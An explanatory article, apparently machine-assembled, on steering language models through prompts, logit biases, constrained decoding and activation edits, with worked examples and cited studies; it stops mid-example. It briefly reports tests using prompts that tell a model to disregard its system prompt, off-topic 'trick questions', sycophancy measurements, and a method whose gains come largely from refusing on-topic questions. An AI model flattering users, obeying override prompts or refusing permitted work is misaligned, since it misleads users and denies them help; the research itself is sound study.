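# Steering a language model through its logits or activations compared with prompting, and the side effects

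## How can a model's behaviour be changed without retraining it?

A language model is a neural network that continues text one small piece at a time. Training sets its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds to any input. Retraining changes those weights, which takes data and computing. Developers often want a smaller change, such as a plainer style or less flattery, and they can get it without changing the weights. They can prompt the model, which means writing instructions into its input. They can also intervene directly by changing the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, or the scores it uses to pick each word. Direct interventions require access to the model's internals or its output scores, so researchers have run most controlled comparisons on open-weight models, which anyone can download, with roughly 2 to 70 billion parameters. Those models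 are much less capable than the strongest systems of late 2026.

An assistant that agrees too readily with its users may fail to correct one who writes, "I'm pretty sure the capital of Australia is Sydney. Right?" A good answer opens by saying that the capital is Canberra.

### From a question to a word

The software first splits the question into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up each token's embedding, a long list of numbers. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that every layer of the network (a transformer, in nearly all current models) reads from and adds to. Each layer has two parts. Attention mostly carries information between token positions, so the vector at the end of the question can take up both "Sydney" and "pretty sure". The multi-layer perceptron works on each position separately and often retrieves facts. *Understanding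 AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the residual stream at any layer as the embedding plus everything the earlier layers have added, leaving aside some rescaling. Activation steering adds an extra vector to this sum, and later layers process it just as they process the output of an earlier layer.

After the last layer the model turns the vector at the final position into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts these scores into probabilities:

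P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

The tokens' relative probabilities depend only on the differences between their logits. If "Yes" has a logit of 3 and "No" a logit of 2, "Yes" is e¹, or about 2.7, times as likely as "No". The program draws a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the whole pass again. An opening "Yes" therefore becomes part of the input for every later token and can commit the rest of the answer to Sydney.

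A developer who wants fewer such answers can change the input, the hidden activations or the logits. The usual way to change the input is to add a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) uses the instruction to "stay truthful" as its baseline for reducing excessive agreement. The added text passes through the same layers as the user's question, and "No" becomes more likely than "Yes" only if the model's processing of that text makes it so.

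To steer the activations, the developer records the model's internal state on agreeable answers and on candid ones, then subtracts the candid average from the agreeable average to get a steering vector. While the model answers, the developer subtracts some multiple of this vector from the residual stream. *RealControlBench* (2026) treats the rest of the forward pass as a function from the edited state to the next-token logits. Every remaining layer runs on the edited state, so the edit can shift the whole answer towards correcting the user, but it can also change behaviour the developer didn't mean to change. The paper also distinguishes the vector's direction from the steering strength, because a bad choice of each causes different failures.

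The developer can edit the logits by lowering the score of "Yes" just before the softmax, or by banning the token. This changes only the choice of word, because the computation that favoured agreement has already finished. The model can still agree by writing "Correct" or "You're right" unless the developer suppresses those too.

### How a prompt differs from a direct intervention

A model treats a prompt as information to interpret along with the rest of the input, so another instruction, such as a user's "please don't contradict me", may outweigh it. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025) tested this with prompts that told the model to disregard its system prompt. On all four models, suppressing a behaviour by direct intervention withstood these prompts better than suppressing it with text. Some of the difference was due to where the text was placed. When the input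 was made longer, the intervention on Gemma-3-12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, did much better than a system prompt at the start of the input, but only about as well as the same text placed after the user's message.

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a mathematical account of the contrast. They describe a model's behaviour as a degree of belief in a concept, for instance a persona, and split the logarithm of the odds into two terms:

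log odds of the behaviour = log prior odds + log evidence from the prompt

Each example in the prompt adds evidence, while a steering vector shifts the prior "in an input-invariant manner", meaning by the same amount whatever the input. Researchers fitted an equation describing both effects to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, giving the model up to 128 examples of a persona's answers and varying the steering strength. The equation's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's probabilities on held-out data.

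The effects of steering and the prompt add together, so even an intervention applied regardless of the prompt does not determine the outcome alone. Steering against agreement lowers the starting odds of "Yes", but a user can raise them again by insisting for long enough. Because the effects add, behaviour can also change suddenly. When the odds are near even, a slightly stronger vector or a few more examples may take the model from rarely showing a behaviour to nearly always showing it.

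Prompts also work by changing activations. A fixed steering vector makes the same edit at every token, whereas a prompt's edits depend on how the model reads the context. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, treat a prompt's effect as a set of edits to the hidden states that differ from token to token, and they train steering methods to imitate that pattern.

Direct intervention can reasonably be called "coercive" if the word means only that the change takes effect without going through an instruction that the model could follow or ignore. In a comment on *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a blog post on the limits of the technique, fiora starlight goes further, comparing steering vectors to drugs and writing of "enforced cognitive changes" and "non-consensually administering steering vectors". Those phrases raise a moral question about model welfare, which can't be settled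 by describing how steering works. Steering also doesn't fully control what a model says. The same commenter recalls Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic held one internal feature at a high value so that its model kept bringing up the Golden Gate Bridge. The model still sometimes got off the subject briefly.

### How researchers measure the effects

Efficacy is how far an intervention produces the behaviour its designers want. A side effect is any other change in the model's output or abilities. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measure both by comparing the steered model with the unsteered one on the same prompts. For efficacy, they have a second language model score each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly it expresses the target concept. For side effects, they mostly use benchmarks, which are standard tests with fixed scoring, such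 as MMLU for general knowledge and MATH for mathematics. The side effect is the accuracy lost, or occasionally gained.

Benchmark accuracy can be measured without judging prose, but it can also mislead. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) steered SmolLM3-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on two-option questions about agreement with a user. When the steering vector acted on every token position, it pushed the model towards the same letter on every question, whichever option matched the user's view. If the agreeable answer had always been option A, this push would have looked like a change in agreeableness.

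Coherence is how fluent, consistent and on-topic the text is. A judge model usually scores it. Some researchers also measure perplexity, which is how improbable the text is under a language model. Perplexity detects garbled sentences but may miss a fluent answer to a different question.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering users because of what they think or want rather than because of the evidence. Agreement alone does not show sycophancy, so *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) labels whether each user claim is valid before grading the reply, and counts agreement with a correct user as appropriate. For factual questions, the cleanest test is to compare the model's answers with and without a user's opinion. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) asks each question alone, with a correct opinion, and with an incorrect one, then separately counts the answers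 that get worse and those that get better. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) first discards questions the model cannot answer reliably, including those where its answer changes when the options are swapped. Its sycophancy rate is the share of the remaining questions on which at least one stated wrong opinion changes the model's correct answer.

In other tests, the researcher asks "Are you sure?" after the model answers and counts how often it changes its answer. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment in which ten models reversed an average of 46% of their classifications. Tests of social sycophancy don't compare responses with a correct answer. The one used in *No Matter Who You Are* (2026) checks advice for needless validation, evasiveness and uncritical acceptance of the user's framing. These behaviours are quite different, and *No Usable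 Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) cites an expert survey which concluded that sycophancy is a fragmented construct. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, the measured rate also changes substantially when the user phrases the input as a question instead of an assertion, so a sycophancy rate is hard to interpret without a description of the test.

Open-ended answers have no answer key, so most of these studies use models as judges. In *SyPS* (2026), for example, a GPT-4-based judge labels each open-ended reply as endorsing the user's framing or giving an independent assessment. Judges make mistakes, and An, Park and colleagues (2026) show a way to detect them in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*. They ran their judge, GPT-4o, on human-written texts already labelled for reading level or politeness, and treated its accuracy there as an approximate ceiling.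 The steered text scored above that ceiling in several categories, which they suggest may be because steering expresses the quality more cleanly than people do. It could equally be that the judge rewards conspicuous cues, in which case it would overrate any method that exaggerates them.

Combined scores can also hide a loss of relevance. AxBench, a widely used steering benchmark from 2025, takes the harmonic mean of three judge scores for expressing the concept, relevance to the request and fluency. An answer with scores of 1, 2 and 2 gets 1.5, as does one with 2, 1 and 2, which expresses the concept fully but drifts from the request. Heyman and Vandeputte examined the three scores separately for their own method and found that its lead over prompting came from stronger expression of the concept. On the 2-billion-parameter model, this came with a noticeable drop in relevance.

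### Why direct control appeals, and why prompting is the baseline

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) set out the case for direct control in *Activation Addition*, and it has changed little since. A developer can turn a steering vector up or down by any amount, whereas a prompt can only be changed in discrete steps. The effect does not always change evenly with strength. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) found that sycophancy fell in two models as strength rose to the chosen setting, but not evenly over the whole range. Steering also takes up no room in the prompt, though this saves little computation in long conversations. Zhengxuan Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, calculates that a 400-token prompt adds about 0.24% to the computation of a typical 7-billion-parameter model at a context of 4,096 tokens. Turner and colleagues' most ambitious argument is a hypothesis that steering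 activations may produce behaviour no prompt can. For example, a model that has seen eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians, but never eloquent mathematics, might be capable of both eloquence and mathematics and still treat the combination as too improbable to write.

In 2020 Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to adjust a model's activations, and by 2022 Subramani and colleagues were finding steering vectors by optimisation, with a separate search for each vector. Turner and colleagues avoided the search in 2023 by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love" and adding the difference back while the model generated text. Contrastive activation addition, which Rimsky and colleagues published in 2024, averaged such differences over many pairs of examples to get a steadier direction. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?*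 (2025) lists sycophancy among the method's targets. In 2025 AxBench compared activation methods with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, and *SteeringControl* tested for unintended changes in other safety-related behaviour. By October 2026 Yang and colleagues were comparing 23 methods on 15 measures.

Prompting is the standard that direct intervention has to meet, partly because it is easy to use. Developers already train models heavily to follow instructions, as Wu points out, and prompts work through commercial interfaces that don't expose activations. Turner and colleagues conceded that prompting was more flexible and cheaper than their own method. Prompting also performs well. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that it outperformed activation methods overall on three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Yang and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2 models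 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, no activation method was more effective than prompting without having larger combined side effects.

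## What happens when the output scores are changed?

A logit bias is a number that the program adds to one token's logit just before the softmax. If token i has logit z and bias b, its probability becomes

P(token i) = exp(zᵢ + bᵢ) / sum over all tokens j of exp(zⱼ + bⱼ)

Since exp(z + b) equals exp(z) × exp(b), adding a bias b to a token's logit z multiplies the token's odds against every unbiased token by eᵇ. Suppose a model can begin its answer only with "Yes", "No" or "Perhaps", with logits of 4, 3 and 1. A bias on "Yes" changes the probabilities as follows.

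| Bias on "Yes" | "Yes" | "No" | "Perhaps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.71 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| −2 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| −100 | about 0 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

In every row, "No" is e², or about 7.4, times as likely as "Perhaps". When "Yes" loses probability, the other tokens gain it in proportion to what they already had, so the method provides no way to select a sensible replacement.

### Why a ban at every step distorts the text

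Banning a token at each step can produce a different mix of text than keeping only the model's outputs that lack the token. Suppose a model starts with A 90% of the time and with B 10% of the time. After A it writes X 99% of the time and Y 1% of the time, and after B it always writes Y. Banning X doesn't affect the first step, so the model still starts with A 90% of the time. It then has to write Y, so A-Y makes up 90% of the output.

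The ban makes A-Y the usual text. Without it, the model writes A-Y only 0.9% of the time (0.9 × 0.01) and B-Y 10% of the time, so A-Y makes up only about 8% of the texts that contain no X (0.009 / 0.109).

Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, give the general formula. At each step, let the feasible mass be the total probability that the model puts on the allowed tokens. Then, for any allowed text,

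P(text with masking) = P(text without masking) / product of the feasible masses along the way

For A-Y, the allowed tokens have a total probability of 1 at the first step and 0.01 at the second, so masking gives the text a probability of 0.009 / (1 × 0.01) = 0.9. Conditioning on the absence of X would divide the probability of every allowed text by 0.109, which preserves their relative probabilities. Masking divides by a number that depends on the text, so it favours texts that pass through points where the allowed tokens were unlikely.

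Masking can greatly change the relative probabilities of valid outputs, even with a simple rule. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example in which a model writes five random binary digits, and the rule allows only 00000 or a string that starts with 1. The 17 allowed strings are equally likely under the original model, so each should appear about 6% of the time. Under masking, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and only zeros can follow it, so 00000 appears 50% of the time.

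To avoid this, the program would have to look ahead and weight each candidate token by the probability that the model goes on to complete an allowed text, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains. In the first example, those weights are 0.01 for A and 1 for B, which amounts to a bias of about −4.6 on A before X comes up. For a real model, the calculation covers every valid continuation, and *GrammarRL* (2026) describes it as generally impractical.

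### Choosing which tokens to ban

OpenAI lets developers set a bias from −100 to 100 for each token on some of its models. Its API reference says that values between −1 and 1 make a token slightly less or more likely, while values near −100 ban it and values near 100 force it. By the arithmetic above, a bias of 1 multiplies a token's odds by 2.7 and a bias of 5 multiplies them by 148. An OpenAI help article uses a bias of 5 to bring the word "microwave" into a sentence about reheating soup, and recommends a smaller value if the model repeats the word too often. Repetition is a risk because the bias still applies after the model has used the word. The option may also be unavailable, since OpenAI's reference page *Create chat completion* warns that parameter support varies between models, particularly newer reasoning models.

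Banning one word usually takes several entries. The help article's example bans "time" twice, once with a leading space and once without, because these are different tokens. A capital letter can also change the token, and a longer word may be made of several tokens. In the forum thread *How do I use logit bias to ban phrases*, a developer tried to ban "assume" in GPT-3.5 using token numbers from an older model's vocabulary, and the ban didn't work. In the right vocabulary, "assume", " assume" and " Assume" each have their own token, but "Assume" without a space splits into two. The second piece is also the end of "presume", so banning it would affect both words. Even if a developer bans every single-token form of a word, the model can still spell it from smaller pieces or use a synonym, such as "saucepan" for "pot".

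### Forcing a format such as JSON

Programs that use a model's answers often need them in JSON, a text format with named fields, such as {"answer": "14"}. Constrained decoding enforces the format by banning, at each step, every token that the format doesn't allow next. This nearly guarantees that the program can read the answer, but researchers disagree about whether it makes the answer less accurate. Accuracy drops most when a small model has to produce the format from its first token, and drops little or not at all when the model can reason first. Much of the disagreement arises because the prompt that requests JSON and the token ban that enforces it are separate changes, and either could reduce accuracy.

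*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separately measured the effects of requesting a format and enforcing it. It tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on maths, science and logic questions. Average accuracy was 61.5% with free answers, 57.3% when the prompt requested a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it, so most of the loss came from the prompt. The mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6 points but raised the share of valid outputs from 55.7% to 92.2%, which is worthwhile for a developer whose software rejects invalid outputs.

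Three newer closed models in the same tests (Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano) lost little or no accuracy with JSON, even under a mask. But when the mask enforced XML, another structured format, GPT-5.4-nano's maths accuracy fell by 59 points as it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". Lee and colleagues suspect that its training prepared it only for JSON.

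*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking cannot make the correct answer less likely if the prompt and the model's reasoning are held fixed and the format allows that answer. The feasible masses in the formula above are never greater than 1, so dividing by them can only raise the correct answer's probability or leave it unchanged. Wrong answers in the right format can also become more likely. The proof doesn't cover masks that change the reasoning itself, and the results for those were mixed. Forcing models to begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on a 2026 mathematics competition by 6.6 points.

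In experiments on models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters, masking matched or beat free decoding when the prompt and format were the same. The gains had different causes. In one task, the mask helped because it contained information about the answer. The model had to join the last letters of four names, reasoning freely before answering in JSON. Llama3-8B scored 53.6% when only JSON was enforced and 71.0% when the mask also required exactly four letters. In one case, a model had correctly listed o, y, a and a but then written "oya", and the mask made it add the missing letter.

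Other gains depended on how answers were scored. Gemma2-9B rose from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, when a mask enforced JSON throughout. Nguyen and colleagues counted any answer outside the exact format as wrong, including valid JSON inside a Markdown code block, which many programs accept. The 0% is therefore weak evidence of how well the model does arithmetic.

Enforcing a format with a mask can make very small models much less accurate. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, tested three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on simple reasoning tasks. Enforcing JSON raised the share of valid answers from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned requests into calendar entries, and the mask lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Formatting failures can't explain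 that drop, because the model produced valid JSON every time with or without the mask. Almost all the errors were in the meeting's length, and one request for 30 minutes became 180. The calendar result comes from one model and one format, though, and another of Ray's models, SmolLM2-1.7B, answered more accurately with the mask than without it.

Reddy and colleagues' explanation is that a model that would normally begin in prose gives an opening brace very little probability, so the mask forces it into text it would rarely write, and the later tokens depend on that text. Asked to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 directly in JSON, their model answered 27, which is the value of 2x − 1 rather than x. When it wrote an unconstrained draft first and then used it to produce the JSON, it correctly answered 14. Drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5% across six models and four datasets, and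 from 15.2% to 39.0% for a 1-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. A draft also lets the model work through the problem, so these gains don't isolate the harm done by masking.

A prompt alone can do similar damage. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested models on hard competition problems that they had to solve inside a long JSON template, without a mask. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about the same with the template (88.7%) as with free reasoning (89.3%), but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5%. Haiku scored 80.7% when a prompt asked for the same details in prose, so most of the loss was due to the format. Lee and colleagues had found no loss for Haiku on maths. The results probably differ because Fan's template was more elaborate, the problems were harder, and many of Haiku's answers ran out of space.

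GPT-4o-mini lost 28 points even with four times the token limit, so running out of space does not fully explain its drop. Its results also varied with the type of enforcement. It scored 60% with free reasoning, 51% in the interface's JSON mode (a difference that could be chance) and 10% when Fan forced it to answer through a function call, where it wrote no reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7, a much stronger model, dropped from 96.2% to 91.0% on another competition, a difference of seven answers out of 133.

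The format itself may not cause some of the measured losses. *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models* (2026) used causal inference to separate the effect of the format from that of the accompanying instructions, and found that the format had no causal effect on GPT-4o in 43 of 48 scenarios. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, was more resilient than GPT-4o. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they reasoned first or reformatted a finished answer in a second pass.

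### A learned bias that raises accuracy

Developers can also use logit bias to improve a model's performance. In *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026) learned a separate bias for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's vocabulary. They then added the same biases at every step. To learn them, they needed only sampled answers, a check on whether each answer was correct, and the probabilities the model had given the tokens in those answers.

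The ideal bias would look ahead, just as exact conditioning does. At each step it would equal the logarithm of the chance that the answer turns out correct if the model writes that token next. This changes with the question and with every word, so a fixed bias can only approximate it. Cohen and colleagues estimated an average for each token from randomly chosen positions in the sampled answers:

score(token) = (1 / number of sampled positions) × sum of 1 / P(token at that position)

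The sum covers only the positions where the token appears in a correct answer. Dividing by the token's probability keeps common tokens from scoring highly just because they are common. The bias is log(score + c), shifted so that the average bias is zero. The small constant c limits the bias on rare tokens, for which there is little evidence.

On 5,000 problems from the MATH benchmark, accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.1%, a gain larger than the statistical uncertainty. The gain of about one point on GSM8K was within the margin of error. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test had only 45 questions, so the gain was three more correct answers. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights worked better.

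The learned biases favoured mathematical layout, digits and tokens that end an answer, and discouraged restating the question or turning the answer into a lesson. A fixed bias can't supply a missing step in a proof, so the improvement probably came from keeping answers focused on the problem and making them easier to score. The unmodified model's low score supports this explanation. It got 34% on GSM8K, whereas Nguyen and colleagues got about 75% from the older Llama3-8B when it reasoned freely and then gave its answer in JSON. A better prompt might have produced some of the gain.

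Cohen and colleagues also trained biases to shorten answers without reducing accuracy. Llama's average answer on MATH fell from 941 tokens to 864, while Qwen3-4B's barely changed. Stronger settings made the model stop too early and get more problems wrong. A fixed steering vector added after the last layer has much the same limits, since it too shifts the logits by roughly fixed amounts.

### Turning up the strength of a system prompt

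A bias can respond to context if the program calculates it afresh at each step. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, do this by running the same model twice on the text so far, once with the developer's system prompt and once with a default such as "You are a helpful assistant". They then combine the two sets of logits:

new logits = custom logits + α × (custom logits − default logits)

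Contrastive decoding combines prompting with direct intervention. It amplifies the difference between a model's output scores under a custom prompt and under a default prompt, so the custom prompt sets the direction of the change and α sets its strength. At α = 0, this is ordinary prompting. Higher values favour words that the custom prompt makes likelier than the default does. For example, suppose two words are equally likely under the custom prompt, but the default prompt makes the first four times as likely as the second. At α = 1, the second word becomes four times as likely as the first.

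The effect was strongest where the system prompt conflicted with the model's training as a helpful assistant. When told to imitate a student who is bad at maths, Qwen-2.5-14B still got 91% of problems right, but at α = 2 it got 11%. The same setting also reduced its accuracy from 92.5% to 75.5% when the prompt described a good student, so part of the fall was a general loss of ability.

For ordinary instructions, such as length limits and output formats, a moderate setting worked best. Llama-3.1-8B's strict score on IFEval, a test of such instructions, rose from 71.8% to 80.3% at α = 1 but fell to 76.7% at α = 2. The method also made the wording of the prompt matter less. Across five phrasings of the same instructions, Qwen-2.5-7B scored between 56.8% and 63.8% with prompting alone, and between 65.0% and 68.6% at α = 1.

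Dong and colleagues also told models to stick to one subject, such as medicine, and refuse everything else. In a second version of the method, they replaced the default prompt with a negative prompt describing the unwanted behaviour, in this case an assistant that answers every question regardless of its role. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B, including those on off-topic questions written to trick the model into answering.

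| Setting | Off-topic questions refused | Trick questions refused | On-topic questions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt alone | 17.9% | 1.4% | 98.9% |
| Default prompt, α = 1 | 60.6% | 15.4% | 72.5% |
| Default prompt, α = 2 | 80.7% | 30.4% | 43.9% |
| Negative prompt, α = 3 | 62.8% | 4.8% | 96.2% |

In Dong and colleagues' figures, acceptance of on-topic questions falls as α increases on all five models with the default prompt, although they write that it stays stable or rises. Much of this version's apparent improvement is therefore a greater tendency to refuse anything. The negative prompt avoids most of the drop in acceptance and still raises ordinary refusals by 45 points, but it does almost nothing against the trick questions. Both versions roughly double the computation for each token. They also need the model's full output logits, so Dong and colleagues tested only open-weight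 models.

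## What happens when the hidden activations are changed?

A steering vector comes from two contrasting sets of examples, such as agreeable and candid answers. The developer averages the model's activations over each set at one layer and subtracts:

v = average activation with the behaviour − average activation without it

The program then adds a multiple of v to the activation h at that layer:

h′ = h + αv

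Here α is the steering strength, positive for more of the behaviour and negative for less.

In *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) had a model write 500 responses showing a trait, such as joy, and averaged the activations over all the tokens in each response. For comparison, they used either 500 responses with the opposite trait or 500 texts the model generated from an empty prompt. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) used multiple-choice questions and recorded the activation at the answer letter. They randomised which letter stood for the behaviour so that the vector wouldn't simply encode the difference between "A" and "B".

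A vector from a few dozen examples depends heavily on which ones the developer happens to pick. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that vectors from 5 to 30 examples varied widely, while those from 200 to 500 were nearly identical, with a cosine similarity above 0.99. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.)

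More examples don't help if the two sets of examples also differ accidentally, because subtraction keeps every consistent difference. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, took ten concepts from AxBench and drew about 90% of the examples from a single cluster of topics. A vector built from simple averages then pointed mostly in the topic's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.85, and its AxBench score fell from 0.565 to 0.306 out of 2. Filtering out directions along which the other concepts also varied brought the score back to 0.543.

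The developer also chooses which token positions to edit. Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered every token of the prompt, while Tan and colleagues steered only the last. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes schedules that edit the final input token and perhaps the first few generated ones, or that gradually weaken the edit over the course of the answer. A brief edit can still affect the whole answer because later tokens depend on earlier ones.

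### Adding, ablating and clamping

Directional ablation removes the part of an activation that lies along a chosen direction. If d is a vector of length 1, the dot product h · d measures how far h extends along d, and ablation subtracts that amount:

h′ = h − (h · d)d

Developers can also get directions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few active features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. A feature's activity is

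f(h) = max(0, e · h + b)

where e and b are learned, and the feature contributes f(h)w to the sum, where w is its direction. To clamp the feature at a value c, the program swaps that contribution for cw and leaves the rest of the activation alone:

h′ = h + (c − f(h))w

Golden Gate Claude used clamping at a high value. *Look Before You Steer* (Khan, Channawar and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a fixed multiple of w, which is ordinary addition with a vector taken from an SAE.

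The three operations differ in how they treat activations with different starting values. Suppose a model has two-dimensional activations and d = (1, 0). For the last column, suppose also that an SAE feature has the same direction as d and that its activity equals the activation's first coordinate.

| Activation | Add 2d | Ablate d | Clamp the feature at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | (5, 4) | (0, 4) | (5, 4) |
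| (0, 4) | (2, 4) | (0, 4) | (5, 4) |

Addition moves both activations by the same amount, so it also affects text unrelated to the behaviour. Ablation leaves (0, 4) unchanged because that activation has no component along d. Clamping changes activations most where the feature was absent, which helps explain why Golden Gate Claude brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

In practice ablation is less selective than this, because ordinary activations rarely have a zero in the right place. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found that activations after the last layer cluster around a shared direction, far from the origin. Suppose ordinary text gives activations near (10, 4) and text with the behaviour gives activations near (13, 4). Ablation takes both to (0, 4), so it moves ordinary text by 10 in order to remove a difference of 3. One correction subtracts only the excess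 over the ordinary average m:

h′ = h − (h · d − m)d

With m = 10, the point (13, 4) moves to (10, 4) and ordinary text does not move. Dang and Ngo instead remove the shared part from d before ablating.

### An edit at the last layer is a change in logits

After the last layer, the model multiplies the activation by a matrix with one row per token to get the logits. Suppose the row for "Yes" is (1, 0), the row for "No" is (0, 1), and the steering direction d is (1, 0). The activation (3, 4) then gives "Yes" a logit of 3 and "No" a logit of 4. Adding 2d raises the "Yes" logit to 5, the same as a logit bias of +2. Ablating d lowers it to 0, the same as a bias of −3. If the activation is (0, 4) instead, adding 2d is still equivalent to a bias of +2, but ablating d changes nothing.

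Real models also normalise the activation before this step by dividing it by its overall size. Dang and Ngo derive the exact effect of ablation with this included:

new logits = τ × (old logits − √n × cos θ × F)

Here n is the number of dimensions and θ is the angle between h and d. F is a fixed list with one number per token, computed from d and the model's output weights. The direction therefore determines which tokens move, by an amount that depends on the context. The positive factor τ multiplies all the logits, so it never changes which token ranks first, but it makes random sampling a little more predictable. On eight models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, the formula correctly predicted the first token after ablation for 96.1% of prompts.

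The same algebra applies to addition. Apart from a similar stretching factor, adding αv changes each logit by α times a fixed number for that token, divided by the size of h. So a steering vector at the last layer is a logit bias that gets weaker as the activation gets larger. Because it favours the same tokens in every context, it can't favour "Yes" in answer to one question and "You're right" in answer to another.

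### What the remaining layers do with the edit

An edit further back can produce different words in different contexts, because the layers after it respond. Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the result as

logits = W × N(h + αv + R(α))

where N is the normalisation and W the output matrix. The residual stream carries αv directly to the output, and R(α) collects everything the later layers do differently because of it. If the edit at a middle layer represents agreement, those layers can turn it into whichever words would express agreement with this user. They can also work against it, which is one way a suppressed behaviour may come back. No simple formula exists for R(α), since the edit spreads through attention to other positions, so researchers have to run the model to find out what a given edit does.

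Later layers may also receive activations unlike any that text produces. In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove, under assumptions they consider practical, that almost surely no prompt can reproduce the internal state that steering creates. A prompt might still produce the same words through different internal states. But the result means that the remaining layers are processing states they wouldn't meet in normal use, which is one reason strong steering can break a model in ways that a strongly worded prompt doesn't.

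The best layer for steering is usually around the middle. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested every layer of four models for seven behaviours. The best results came from layers 11 to 16 in the three models with 32 layers (Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), but from layers 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28. A developer therefore can't assume that the best layer number, or even the best relative depth, will be the same in another model.

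### Why a coefficient does not carry over

Whether a given push is large depends on the activation it acts on. Adding 2d to (3, 4), which has length 5, moves it by 40% of its length. Adding the same vector to (30, 40) moves it by 4%. Relative strength expresses this as a ratio:

relative strength = length of αv / typical length of h

The typical length of the residual stream changes with depth and architecture, as Raj explains, and grows with model size, according to *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026). The same α can therefore be a small push at one layer and an overwhelming one at another. Published coefficients are also hard to compare because researchers define the unit differently. In one vision-language model, *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) reports activations with lengths of about 244 to 391 and steering vectors with lengths of 33 to 59. A coefficient of 1 is then a push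 about a seventh as long as the activation if it multiplies the raw vector, but a push as long as the activation itself if the unit is the activation's length.

In *Compositional Literary Primitives in Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026), steering required coefficients of 8 to 14 on a Llama model and 200 to 1,200 on a Gemma model. The paper attributes the gap mainly to how the two SAEs scale their features. But its steering formula already divides by each feature's length, so the activations themselves probably differ in size too.

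Relative strength makes the numbers comparable, but the same relative strength can have different effects at different layers. With relative strength fixed at 0.20, Raj measured how far steering one behaviour changed the others, and found a much larger effect at about 42% of a model's depth than at any other depth tested. Directions at the same layer can also need different coefficients to produce the same change. For each of 100 features at one layer of Gemma-2-2B, Khan and colleagues looked for the smallest coefficient that would raise the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. 88 features needed a coefficient between 2 and 10, and the other 12 had not produced the change even at 20.

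The effect of a steering vector depends far more on its direction than on its length. The steering vectors Raj tested changed the probability of the target answer by 12.4 percentage points on average. When Raj replaced each one with random vectors of the same length, the average effect was close to zero.

### Too little, enough, too much

As steering strength rises, the usual pattern is little visible effect, then a usable range, then repetition or nonsense. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain this with a simplified model in which the edit acts directly on the logits. Let M be how much more likely a token is in the examples with the behaviour than in those without it, measured as an average difference in log probability. Steering then multiplies each token's probability by an exponential factor, after which the softmax makes the probabilities sum to 1:

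P(token at strength α) is proportional to P(token) × exp(α × M)

Suppose a model steered towards joy has three possible next words. "Fine" has an M of 0, "happy" an M of 2 and "ecstatic" an M of 3.

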